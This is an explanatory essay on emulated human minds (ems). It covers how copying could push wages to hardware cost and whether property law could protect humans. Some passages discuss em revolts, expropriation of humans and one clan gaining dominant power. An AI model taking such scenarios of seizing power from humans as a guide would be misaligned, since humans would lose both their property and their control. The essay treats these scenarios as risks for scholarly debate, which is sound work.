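# Emulated minds without global coordination: would property rights and competition make their world safe or dangerous?

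## Emulated workers, and why copying pushes their wages down

An emulated mind, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. Older writing calls it an upload. Making one would require whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. Nobody has made an em or is close to making one. Economists and philosophers have studied the prospect because an em would do a person's work, but since it would be software, its holder could save, transmit, speed up, delete and, most importantly, copy it.

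Much of this work assumes uncoordinated development, in which many firms and states create ems and no global agreement limits who may make, copy or run them. Writers disagree about whether such a world would be safe. Some trust property and law to keep it peaceful. Others expect competition to gradually remove most of what makes a life worth having, or fear large groups of copies that act as one. The economist Robin Hanson set out the economic argument behind these disagreements in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which is that once people can copy workers, pay falls towards the cost of keeping a copy running.

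### How a scan becomes a worker

In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) lists three things the technology needs: fast, cheap and highly parallel computers; scanners that resolve brain tissue in fine spatial and chemical detail; and a model of each type of brain cell that maps incoming signals to outgoing signals and to changes inside the cell. With current methods, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. Software then traces every neuron through the images and records where it touches others. The last step is to put the right cell model at each point on the resulting map, connect the models as the cells were connected, and run the emulation.

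None of this requires anyone to understand how a brain thinks. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing what the program does. Similarly, the engineers would need to know how a synapse (the junction between two neurons) responds to a signal, but not how a hundred trillion synapses together produce thought. Hanson thinks a good enough model exists because physics is local and finite and because brains keep working through small disturbances. He concedes that the model may be hard to find, and that emulations built on a slightly wrong one, such as a model that gets the hormonal control of emotion wrong, would probably go mad.

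An em in this sense is an emulation, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causes. The report calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. Hanson's economics doesn't depend on whether an em would feel anything, because an employer pays for work such as drafting a contract, which the em does either way.

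Because an em is software, its state can be copied from one machine to another. If the first machine keeps running, there are then two identical minds, which diverge as their experiences differ. The copy already has the original's skills, so it needs no childhood or professional training. A saved copy also serves as a backup. If the hardware is destroyed, the em can resume on a new machine, losing only what happened since the last save. An em can also travel by being sent as a file to another machine.

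How fast an em runs depends on how much is spent on its hardware. In io9's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson estimates that an em running twice as fast needs about twice the hardware, so the cheapest ems might run at a thousandth of human speed and the most expensive at a million times it. Early ems would have a much narrower range. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, puts the ceiling on present hardware at about five times human speed, because the model has to update every neuron each tenth of a millisecond and all its chips must synchronise before the next step.

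Deletion also affects the economics, because an em that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per working hour as one that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. Hanson imagines a plumber who makes a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does one two-hour job, then all but one of them end, and the survivor takes the rest of the day off. The plumber remembers a life of two-hour working days, while customers get 2,000 hours of plumbing a day.

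### Where the technology stands

Brain emulation is a small field, and its results so far come from small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and they found that no method had yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any organism's brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to their report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. In March, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described a model of some 140,000 fly neurons that walks a simulated body towards food, stops to groom and then eats. By the company's own account, the model barely learns and covers only a handful of behaviours, and its engineers chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. In September, Januszewski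 and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, presented the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It is the largest such map so far, with just over 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion. In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on an effort to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to gather over five years, though its feasibility is still in doubt. The 2025 report's project lead, Schons, guesses in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, but adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. That first human emulation would still not be an em, because it would be a generic brain assembled from many people's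 data.

Learning is the most important unsolved problem in emulating a worker. Most existing models keep the strength of every connection fixed. According to the LessWrong memo, a human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories and so could not hold down a job. Nobody yet knows the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, and high-resolution scanning methods cannot track those changes because they destroy the tissue they scan.

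Hanson's scenario also depends on people learning to copy brains before they can design intelligence from scratch, which the 1994 essay explicitly assumes turns out to be very hard. In the io9 interview, Hanson still expected machines to need two to four centuries to match humans in most tasks. That forecast now looks too slow. The memo forecasts human-level AI well before the first em, and notes that a current AI model writes a 2,000-word text for a few cents, while an em on today's chips would take several hours and cost about $40,000 an hour. The em scenario is therefore much less plausible as a prediction of who will do the world's work. The wage argument still applies, because it covers any worker that its owner, its employer or the worker itself can copy at will.

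### From one willing lawyer to a whole trade

Hanson begins with a single em, a contract lawyer who does not care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy will start without them. Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree if she judged that the copy would find its life worth living. Since the copy can practise law immediately, that depends on whether a lawyer's pay, plus the interest on any money the copy starts with, covers the lowest income it would be content to live on.

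The copy doesn't need any money to start with. If the expected wage for lawyers exceeds that minimum by enough to repay a loan, a lender can pay for the new brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its earnings and still be glad to exist. The lender could be the original, a bank, or an investor who takes a share of the risk, so lawyers' savings don't limit the number of copies. Hanson then returns to the original's own feelings. The original may enjoy having another of herself around and will dislike the competition. The balance of these feelings raises or lowers the wage at which she agrees to be copied, but such a wage still exists.

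Most lawyers may find this reasoning repellent and refuse to be copied, but their refusal does less to hold up wages than it would among humans. If one human lawyer in a thousand is happy to work for a tenth of the usual fee, that lawyer takes on a few clients and the other 999 hardly notice. But an em with the same disposition can make enough copies to serve every client in the country. Willing ems and their copies can keep making more copies until the wage falls to the lowest they will accept. Hanson adds the condition that there must be enough willing ems to prevent them from conspiring to keep pay up. If there are, the wage for contract law ends up near the lowest that any competent em lawyer will take. Many of the former lawyers lose their work even though there are now more lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one woman.

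Copying can also push down wages in trades where no em has any training. If plumbers or actuaries earn more than an em's minimum plus the cost of learning the job, somebody will finance copies to learn it. That holds even if scanning is expensive and volunteers are rare, though displacement would then be slower. It would also be slower because early ems would lack good bodies, which is why Hanson expects janitors to be safe for longer than programmers. Copies of one mind also think alike, which is a handicap in creative work, though it may be an advantage in contract law, where clients like a known quantity. And people learn most jobs by working next to those who already do them, which takes time even for clever newcomers. These frictions could matter a great deal to anyone living through the transition, but they don't change the level to which wages eventually fall.

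Wages in the essay are per unit of work produced, not per hour. A fast em may earn a lot per hour of clock time and still be poor, because it has paid for the hardware that makes it fast.

Thomas Malthus, the English economist, argued around 1800 that population grows until it has eaten up any gain in living standards. That was roughly true for most of history, but for the last few centuries economies have grown faster than people could have children, so wealth per head has risen. Hanson points out that this period covers only about a dozen generations. Copying would remove the limit on population growth that made it possible, since a human worker takes some twenty years to raise, whereas factories could make em hardware as fast as anyone could pay for it. In the 2012 talk, Hanson suggests that an economy which now doubles about every 15 years might double every month or even every week,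 because factories could then make workers, the one input they can't make today. On this account, wages fall because the population grows even faster than the economy.

### A worked example

It may seem odd that everyone's pay should collapse while the economy booms. A standard production function, the formula economists use to relate inputs to output, shows how the two go together. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, uses it for the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning technology that can replace human workers in every task. For ems it works in the same way. Let

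Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is total output, A the level of technology, K the stock of ordinary capital such as machines, buildings and railways, and L the number of workers, human and em together. The exponents, picked here for illustration, give workers 60% of all income and the owners of capital 40%. In a competitive market an employer pays a worker what one more worker adds to output, which is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

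wage = 0.6 × A × (K / L)^0.4

The wage therefore depends on technology and on capital per worker. If technology and total capital stay fixed, doubling the workforce cuts the wage by about a quarter.

Now suppose that a million people earn $100,000 a year each, and that the em subsistence wage, which just covers the computing, energy and communication an em needs to keep running, is $10,000. As long as the wage is higher than that, another copy pays for itself, so copying continues until the wage has fallen to a tenth of its old level. For the wage to fall that far, the workforce has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.4) = 10^2.5, or about 316. Output then grows by a factor of 316^0.6, or about 32.

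| | Before copying | Copying, capital fixed | Copying, capital up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 million | 316 million | 3.16 billion |
| Wage | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| All wages together | $100 billion | $3.2 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Income of capital owners | $67 billion | $2.1 trillion | $21 trillion |
| Total output | $167 billion | $5.3 trillion | $53 trillion |

In the middle column, a human who lives off wages loses nine-tenths of their pay, while one who lives off capital becomes 32 times richer. How many people would live off capital is a large question about property.

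The example simplifies by treating all workers as interchangeable and the whole economy as a single trade. It also assumes that labour and capital can substitute for each other in the particular way this formula allows. If extra workers were less useful without extra machines than the formula assumes, fewer copies would cause the same fall in wages. Finally, the example holds technology constant while the workforce grows 316-fold. Technology would have to become ten times as productive to cancel the fall.

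Fixed capital is the least realistic assumption. Each machine in the middle column earns 32 times what it used to, so people would rush to build more. But in the last column, where copying can respond, a tenfold increase in capital raises the wage only until further copying brings it back to $10,000, with ten times as many workers. Capital would protect wages only if it kept pace with the workforce, and investors have no interest in ensuring that. They will put money into whichever returns more, ems or machines. The wage floor would, however, be higher than today's interest rates suggest, because an em's running cost includes interest on its hardware, and rates would be high in an economy growing this fast.

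In Barnett's account, wages depend on how fast computing hardware grows relative to other capital and technology. In the short run, hardware may multiply much faster than railways and factories, which would push wages down. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But technology may also grow quickly with so many new minds working on it, and Barnett thinks it plausible that wages would hold up or even rise for many years. The long run looks worse because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that AGI drives human wages below what a human needs to live within 20 years, and a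 two in three chance within a century. These odds are Barnett's personal judgements about AGI and are not derived from the model.

Better technology raises wages, but this looks less likely to keep pay up for ems than Barnett suggests for AGI, because higher wages prompt willing ems to copy themselves again. A shortage of chips could keep wages high for a time. While hardware is scarce, its rent rises until it takes everything an em can earn, but humans, who don't need chips to work, are still paid well. How long this lasts depends on how fast factories can make more chips.

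### More workers, more customers

The usual reply to such fears is that workers are also buyers. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, thought the new frames would put them out of work for good, but employment and pay both rose over the next two centuries. The population of the United States has multiplied in that time without dragging wages down. If immigrants all enter one trade, pay in that trade may fall. If they entered all trades at once, each native worker would face more competitors and more customers in the same proportion, and the economy would simply be bigger. By this reasoning, adding a trillion ems would also enlarge the economy without lowering wages.

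The objection is right that demand grows. In the worked example, total income rises 32-fold, and its recipients spend it. But pay depends on how much capital and land each worker has to work with, and a new worker adds demand without adding either. Barnett illustrates this with a thought experiment. Duplicating the Earth, with every worker, machine and field on it, would double output and leave wages unchanged, but duplicating only the workers would lower wages. American growth was closer to the first case, because tools, farmland and technical knowledge grew at least as fast as the population. Copying is an extreme version of the second, because it can add workers far faster than immigration ever has, and in every skilled trade at once.

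Defenders of the wage argument often respond with the example of the draft horse. People want far more hauling done now than in 1900, but horses got none of the extra work because a lorry could do it for less than the price of a horse's feed. On this view, earlier inventions spared human workers because each one replaced people in only some tasks and still needed people to run it. An em needs no human operator, and once it can control machinery, it can do almost any task.

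If an em does the same work as a human lawyer and costs $10,000 a year, no client will pay the human more than $10,000. If the em drafts twice as many contracts in the year, no client will pay the human more than $5,000. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. It is the principle that two parties both gain from trade when each does what it gives up least to do, even if one of them is worse at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but observes that it guarantees only some gain from trade, which may not buy enough food to live on. Humans would still have jobs, but those jobs might pay less than the price of a loaf of bread a day.

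A good reply to the horse story is that horses depended on their owners for food, while people grow their own. If a billion people agreed to trade only with one another, they could carry on as before, with the same farms and doctors, whatever the ems did. If they then opened their borders to em goods, they would gain by the usual argument for free trade, as Manhattan's residents would if they found a door to a second Japan. However, the comparison with Japan overstates what the ems would bring to the trade. A rich country has its own land and capital, and its workers earn high wages at home. The ems would bring only their labor, and they would undercut any other worker by accepting the price of their electricity as pay.

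The billion people also have to own their farms, because a field can grow wheat or hold a building full of computers. Hanson thinks that billions of ems could live and work in one high-rise, given enough power and cooling. The rent on any plot that suits such a building would rise to what the ems in it could pay, and a tenant farmer would have to match that rent or leave. Food is affordable in Manhattan today, despite the rents, only because farmland elsewhere is cheap. If rents everywhere rose above Manhattan's, people with nothing but wages would starve. Suppose all labour were free. Everything would then cost only as much as the land and materials that go into it, so someone who owned a few acres would live in luxury, but someone who owned no land could not buy a loaf of bread.

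Sceptics can fairly say that this applies only once land has run short, and that the world might be comfortable for a long time before then. How long depends more on the speed of growth than on the amount of land. The formula can include land as a third input, fixed in supply, with a tenth of all income going to land, 60% to labour and 30% to capital. If workers and capital then grow at the same rate and technology stands still, the wage falls so slowly that a tenfold drop requires both to multiply ten billion times. That is about 33 doublings, which would take five centuries at the present pace of one every 15 years, but less than three years at one a month, the pace Hanson considers possible. No one should trust such a formula across ten orders of magnitude, but it does show that rapid growth could make land scarce much sooner.

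So the horse comparison holds for wages. It shows that, contrary to the objection from demand, a worker's market value can fall below the worker's upkeep while the total amount of work keeps growing. It is less useful for predicting whether people would survive, because horses, unlike people, could not own land or shares.

### Where the floor lies

How far wages fall depends on what an em costs, and at today's prices ems would be too expensive to lower wages at all. The LessWrong memo estimates that running one em at human speed would take about 20,000 of the H100 chips that AI companies use, with an optimistic figure of 10,000 and a pessimistic one of 40,000. Nearly all of that capacity is needed for memory, because the state of every synapse must be stored even when it is idle. At $2 per chip per hour, the em would cost $40,000 an hour, against about $200 for a senior professional. Even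 if the same chips ran it at five times human speed, its work would cost 40 times as much as the work of the person it was copied from. Running it continuously would cost about $350 million a year, so the price would have to fall about 35,000-fold to reach the $10,000 a year in the worked example. That would take three decades if the price of computing halved every two years, though the best-paid humans would face competition long before then. Cheaper ways of modelling neurons could shorten the wait. The memo describes large savings as possible but cannot estimate their size.

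Once hardware is cheap, ems' unwillingness to work for low pay could stop wages from falling all the way to subsistence. Hanson distinguishes two limits on the fall. At the first, set by values, almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. At the second, set by subsistence, ems cannot support themselves on less. If people's attitudes stayed as they are, wages would stop at the first limit, because few people who would make productive ems would now agree to work for bare upkeep. But the argument holds even if only a few accept, because they can be copied. If 99% of scanned people refused, the workforce would be made up of different people, but its pay would be much the same. Copying those who accept low pay also shifts the attitudes of the em population towards those of its most willing members, which has consequences well beyond wages.

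Subsistence for an em is also less grim than it sounds. In the io9 interview, Hanson remarks that ems in virtual reality need never feel hunger, disease or physical pain, and that splendid surroundings would cost little compared with running the em's brain. Employers would not gain by making conditions as bad as possible, because if an em lives too poorly to work well, they lose more in output than they save. But an em earning the minimum has no margin, so it stops running if its wage falls below its running cost and it has no savings.

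Training costs would keep some wages permanently above running cost. According to Hanson's formula, as given by io9, the wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training an em for that job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose hardware costs $10,000 a year and training a specialist costs $200,000, borrowed at 10%, for $20,000 a year in interest. If the world needs a thousand such specialists, one em trains, a thousand copies share the interest at $20 each, and the job can pay $10,020. If the world needs only one, that em has to earn $30,000 for anyone to finance the training. The fewer workers an occupation needs, the further its wage would stay above running cost.

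The last term in the formula matters when a trade is expensive to enter. Suppose one em has spent $200,000 on training and made its thousand copies. A second em considering the trade must spend the same amount, and can foresee that competition between the two groups will drive pay down to about $10,000, too low to recover the money. It may well stay out. The first em's copy clan, meaning all the ems descended from one scanned person, can then charge more than its costs, up to the point where a rival would find entry worthwhile. Hanson compares this to the software business, where the first copy costs a fortune and the rest cost nothing, and expects some clans to decide centrally how many copies to make so they can keep prices up. In the lawyer example, there were too many willing ems for them to collude, but collusion becomes possible again when a trade has a single trained clan, because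 only copies of the same person have to agree.

Two things work against such a clan. First, Hanson suspects that minds may grow rigid after a few centuries of experience, so the clan would have to train a younger backup again and its lead would never be permanent. Second, it would compete with what Hanson calls open source ems, who let anybody copy them and will do nearly any job for the price of the hardware. Anyone who wanted higher pay would have to show how much better they were than a competent worker who charges nothing beyond the hardware.

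## The case that law and property would keep the peace

If copying drives pay down to the price of hardware, a human's living depends on what else they own and whether ems respect their ownership. Hanson is fairly hopeful about both. In the 1994 essay, he predicts that total wealth will rise as wages fall, so most people could end up richer than before. He expects ems to leave that wealth alone for the same reasons that people today mostly leave one another's alone, which doesn't require ems to be unusually kind.

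### Two households

In the worked example, the wage falls from $100,000 to $10,000 while every dollar of capital income grows to about $32. Suppose two households each earn $100,000 in wages before the fall. One also receives $5,000 a year from shares, and the other owns nothing.

| | Household with shares | Household without |
|---|---|---|
| Income before copying | $105,000 | $100,000 |
| Wages after | $10,000 | $10,000 |
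| Capital income after | $158,000 | $0 |
| Income after | $168,000 | $10,000 |

A household breaks even if its extra capital income makes up for the $90,000 it loses in wages. If c is its capital income before copying, then

100,000 + c = 10,000 + 31.6 × c

and c comes to about $2,900. At a return of 5% a year, that takes savings of a little under $60,000. It is less than a twentieth of what each worker would receive if the million workers owned the economy's capital in equal shares. The break-even point also falls as ems get cheaper. With an em subsistence wage of $1,000, the same formula makes capital income rise a thousandfold, and $100 a year would be enough.

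Hanson argues, without numbers, that humans could stop working and still grow richer if most of them held a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to ems, and a large part of em wages went to repay those loans. The 32-fold figure leaves out income from these loans because the example behind it counts only income from ordinary capital. The 316 million workers in that example, nearly all of them ems, also spend about $3.2 trillion a year on hardware, energy and communication, and part of that is interest to whoever financed them.

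Humans would also have an advantage as savers, because they are slow. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, a payment due next year is a thousand subjective years away. If fast ems can also build up wealth faster, Hanson expects interest rates to rise with their speed, which would reward slower savers. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he suggests that asset values would double about as fast as the economy. If they doubled every month, a human's $1,000 investment would grow to about $4 million in a year.

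The economist Bryan Caplan thinks humans in Hanson's scenario would be very rich and ultimately in charge, though he does not find its monthly doubling of the economy credible. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), he compared these humans to the majority shareholders of General Motors, saying that nobody pities the shareholders for not assembling the cars themselves.

### Why short people don't kill tall people

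Shareholders depend on other people to keep paying them, and ems might default on their loans and seize the rest of the capital. Hanson answers this worry with similar questions about people today. He asks what would happen if children refused to repay their student loans or fund their parents' pensions, or if short people rose up tonight and killed all the tall people.

Most societies contain many groups that could take over if their members acted together, yet such revolts are rare. Short people, for example, don't band together to kill tall people. Hanson thinks this is partly because they can't tell where the killing would end, since it might spread to other groups such as blond people. Short people also have tall friends. Defenders of the argument sometimes add that clever people could perhaps beat everyone else in a fight but don't think of themselves as a side. Likewise, being software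 may give an em lawyer with human clients and creditors little reason to join other ems in a war on humans.

Violence is more common between groups that live apart. Hanson's examples are neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under a government of another ethnicity, and slaves and other segregated classes. He concludes that the best way to keep the peace is to let ems live and work among humans and let both borrow, lend and sell through the same institutions. Banishing ems to space or the seas might be unwise, and taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property might be even less wise.

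This generalisation from history has exceptions, so integration at best makes violence less likely. Germany's Jews were well integrated before 1933, and Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda shared villages and a language before the genocide of 1994. Height is also an easy example, because nobody has built a political movement on it.

### A country to retire in

In 2009 Hanson asked a class of law and economics students what sort of robots they would like the future to contain. Most wanted weak ones that would be short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts mostly agreed that the priority was to give robots the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that law matters more than either keeping robots weak or giving them the right values.

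Hanson points out that someone who had to emigrate would want a country with people they liked, cheap goods, demand for their skills, and little risk of robbery or murder. They would not look for stupid and sickly neighbors, or choose a country from surveys of national values. A retiree would care less about demand for their skills but just as much about the rest. Humans living among far more capable minds would be like retirees, with savings to protect and little to sell. They would need those minds to be law-abiding enough to respect property. Hanson adds that the minds should keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to humans. Ems then could not discard the law that protects human savings without putting their own contracts at risk.

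Hanson allows for some exceptions. Newcomers who can vote might overturn the law, and very unhappy ones might revolt. Their tastes also matter a little. Those who love hiking will crowd the trails, and those who share one's taste in food will lead local shops to stock more of it. He expects these effects to be small compared with peace and productivity.

One reply is that minds sharing our values would be worth more to us than minds that merely trade with us. This depends on what sharing a value means. Two people who each prize their own comfort share a value in one sense, but each is working for their own comfort, not the other's. If ems instead wanted humans to be comfortable, humans would gain far more than any trade could give them, because ems across the whole economy would be trying to help them.

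The reply is correct about the best possible outcome. However, nobody can easily check what a cleverer mind values, because its unfamiliar conduct might serve good or bad ends. A court can check whether that mind has paid its debts. People already make this distinction when they judge their friends by their values but control companies with rules. An inspector can find out whether a firm gave its staff their breaks, but can hardly find out whether its policy on breaks was the best one for everybody.

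A commenter under Hanson's post asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not give them other good values too. With ems, engineers could only choose whom to scan and copy, because an em's values come from the person scanned. Ems would have human values from the start, but mostly in the less helpful sense that they would want things for themselves, as a copy of someone who loves comfort would want its own comfort.

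### Paying later generations to stay loyal

The philosopher David Chalmers warned that if a powerful artificial mind were merely neutral about human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run. In his 2010 reply on Overcoming Bias, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson considers how much each of the ordinary reasons for fearing foreigners depends on their values.

Fear of strangers depends on how different they are, and it made sense for ancestors who could keep the peace only with people they knew. Since then, humans have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between people who have little in common as long as they can translate each other's languages and know what behaviour to expect. A more reasonable fear is that richer newcomers will outbid us for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. But this competition gets worse the more their tastes resemble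 ours, and it threatens our access to such things more than our lives. Hanson thinks that modest savings now and secure property later could support many surviving descendants. War and theft remain dangers, but the methods that have reduced them over the last few centuries rely on commitments and on monitoring important acts, and very little on sympathy.

Many readers took this to mean that robots were nothing to fear, so Hanson added a note denying it and listing two priorities. He wanted humans and the new minds to live intermingled, so that many alliances would include both. He also wanted them to use the same or similar institutions, with as few formal distinctions between the two groups as possible.

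A second reply to Chalmers, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), treats the problem as a conflict between generations. Older people want the young to treat them well while both are alive, and to keep some of their customs after the older people die. Retirement savings serve the first wish. Conditional bequests could serve the second, but courts enforce few such conditions because people dislike letting the dead control the living. Hanson proposes that courts enforce them. Someone could then leave a fund that paid ems every year to keep a forest standing or a language in use, and at high interest rates even a small fund could pay a great deal.

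In his blog summary, Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that once such contracts were established in legal practice, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of unravelling contract law as a whole. He considers contracts far easier and safer than Chalmers's ideal, which was a proof that artificial minds would always keep certain benign values and build only successors that kept them too. He notes that contracts have many successful precedents, but concedes that they might not work in every scenario.

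Paid loyalty also has limits. A court can confirm that the forest still stands, but not that anyone cares about it, and the payments have to stay larger than whatever the ems could earn by cutting it down. A commenter under the summary raised the more serious problem that a majority can do great harm without breaking any law. A hundred trillion artificial minds might vote to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. They could supply everyone who already breathes it and charge newcomers the market rate. Hyperinflation could also wipe out old savings while every contract remained formally in force. Hanson's exception for newcomers who can vote therefore looks much larger when the newcomers outnumber the natives by thousands to one.

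### What has to hold

The income that humans expect from ems depends on courts that make ems repay their loans. A copy that starts life in debt would be better off if it could default. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse to lend to any em whose fellow copies had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to a whole copy clan at once. Either arrangement makes one em bear the consequences of another's default, and he notes that the law would have to allow this.

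Power also has to stay divided. The worry about being next would not restrain a group strong enough to be sure of winning every round. Another commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* objected that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the powerful from cheating, and that good law must therefore include ways to prevent centralised power. The economist Roger Myerson similarly warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI's productivity gains may concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions, unless people reinforce those institutions' local foundations.

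Hanson gives little reason to expect that power would stay spread out among ems. In his 1994 essay, he sees no clear military consequences beyond the general risks of rapid change. Em soldiers with recent backups would not need to fear death, but he treats this as another case of cheap labour, which doesn't show whether attack would become easier than defence or how fast a country could arm. If the military consequences are unclear, one country or one large clan could become far more powerful than the rest.

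Finally, humans need to own a range of assets before wages fall. Hanson proposes letting people sell fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He worries about tax rules that push families to put most of their savings into a house, and about people who decline to diversify and later demand that politicians rescue them. People would also have to sell early, because a tenth of a human lawyer's future earnings will sell for very little once investors expect cheap ems.

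### People who own nothing

In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes called the 1994 essay's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson and Hughes (2007) debated it by email, and a journal published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes said that he did not feel safe even though he owned some mutual funds, because unaccountable elites would make the decisions, and that the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day owned no funds. He wanted a basic income for everyone, limits on copying and a slower transition. He also said that giving everyone in the world mutual fund shares would be a welcome addition to the scenario.

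Hanson denied being against any of this. He said economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest, then consider what regulation would change. The original essay had recommended taxing ems and copies, if politicians felt they had to act, and giving the money to those who would otherwise lose. But Hanson asked whom Hughes counted as poor. Much-copied ems would be the poorest by income per head but the richest by income per clan, since their clans would have the most members. Ems that a limit on copying prevented from existing would have less than anybody. Humans would have far higher incomes than ems but would also cost far more to keep alive, so many would be poorer relative to their needs. A tax on ems to benefit humans could take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

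Hughes replied that "rich to poor" was a sufficient rule, whatever the recipients were made of and however many there were. When Hanson pressed him, Hughes admitted that deciding whether to treat a clan as one rich individual or a vast number of poor ones was a serious problem. He wondered about a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies. The two agreed that humans who could become ems and refused would have a weaker claim to support, but Hughes feared a politics that described everyone who stayed biological as undeserving.

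Restoring all one million human workers in the worked example to their old wage would cost $90 billion a year, about 4% of the $2.1 trillion that goes to owners of capital. The economy could easily afford what Hughes wanted, and a levy on capital income would take nothing from poor ems. But the ems would have a claim on the money too. Divided among all 316 million workers, $90 billion comes to about $285 each a year, which would not keep a human alive. So we can't say what redistribution would do for humans without property until we answer Hanson's question about who counts as poor.

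Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about raising wages by law. Hanson imagined an em called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers when hardware costs $1 a year per em and the legal minimum wage is $100. Hiring them openly would cost $1 million a year. If Smith instead makes 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to complain. To stop this, inspectors might have to examine every computer able to run an em efficiently, and every country would have to take part. Hughes accepted that this would require global governance, and hoped that better technology would make enforcement cheap enough for democracies to choose it.

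Neither of them thought that secure property alone would protect people who have none. In *Human Legacies*, Hanson writes that once robots do nearly all the work, humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

### From neighbours to retirees

Hanson developed the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). The book keeps the argument from law, but ems and humans no longer live side by side. Ems crowd into a few tall cities full of hot computer hardware, where humans could hardly live, and typically run about a thousand times faster than humans. Humans control most of the rest of the Earth and retire comfortably on their investments in the em economy. Hanson's summary in *Human Legacies* adds that ems could easily buy the rest of the planet but would not care enough to, beyond securing energy, raw materials and cooling. If so, rents outside the em cities might stay low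 enough for humans to afford food. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that ems would leave the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while".

This picture fits poorly with the earlier advice. In 1994 Hanson named geographic and cultural separation as the conditions under which groups do fight, and the em cities have both. The remaining integration is mostly institutional. In a passage of the book that Econlib quotes, Hanson writes that ems may be reluctant to expropriate humans, meaning to take their property by force or by changing the law, if both rely on closely connected legal, financial and political systems and if many ems keep direct social ties to humans. He has a reason to expect such connections. *Human Legacies* points out that shared languages, laws and governments are among the longest-lasting things people make, because they are so hard to change. Ems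 are so much like humans that they could step into existing firms, professions and legal roles without anyone having to redesign them.

In the later work, humans would also have an ally in retired ems. An em whose mind had grown too rigid to compete could retire to a slower speed and live on its savings. Retired ems would depend on the same property law as retired humans, and would be just as exposed to the wars and revolutions within em civilisation that Hanson now considers the main long-run danger. Working ems who expected to retire would also have a stake in that law. This argument is better than the one about short people because it identifies a specific group in em society with a reason to defend idle owners.

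Hanson's confidence in a peaceful retirement for humans is limited. The book calls it "a reasonable hope". When Caplan objected that a great many em generations would pass in one human year, each with its own chance to seize human property, Hanson answered that calling something a reasonable hope is quite different from telling people not to worry. He also said that his forecast covers only the em era, perhaps a year or two of ordinary time, and that he can say little about what would happen to humans after that.

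Hanson does not retreat from the argument in his more recent statements. In 2026 he was still presenting the scenario in *The Age of EM*, a talk recorded by the Foresight Institute. That September he published a blog post, *Don't Other AIs*, in line with a charge he has made for some time. He says that when people hear that AIs may become very different from us and very capable, they respond with an instinctive fear of difference and a wish to control them. He thinks this instinct explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that concern about AI is partly a fear of an uncontrolled other, but questions whether such a fear is always a prejudice.

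## The case that competition would change what minds value

The argument from law depends on the assumption that what ems want will not change. They would start as copies of people, with the usual mixture of ambition, laziness and affection, and courts would stop them from robbing one another. But a population of ems can come to want different things even if no em changes its mind, because some ems will have more copies than others. This is one kind of value drift, which means any change over time in what minds want. Experience and deliberate alteration can also cause it. If values drifted far enough, a world with perfect courts could still lose most of what its founders cared about.

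### What lenders look for

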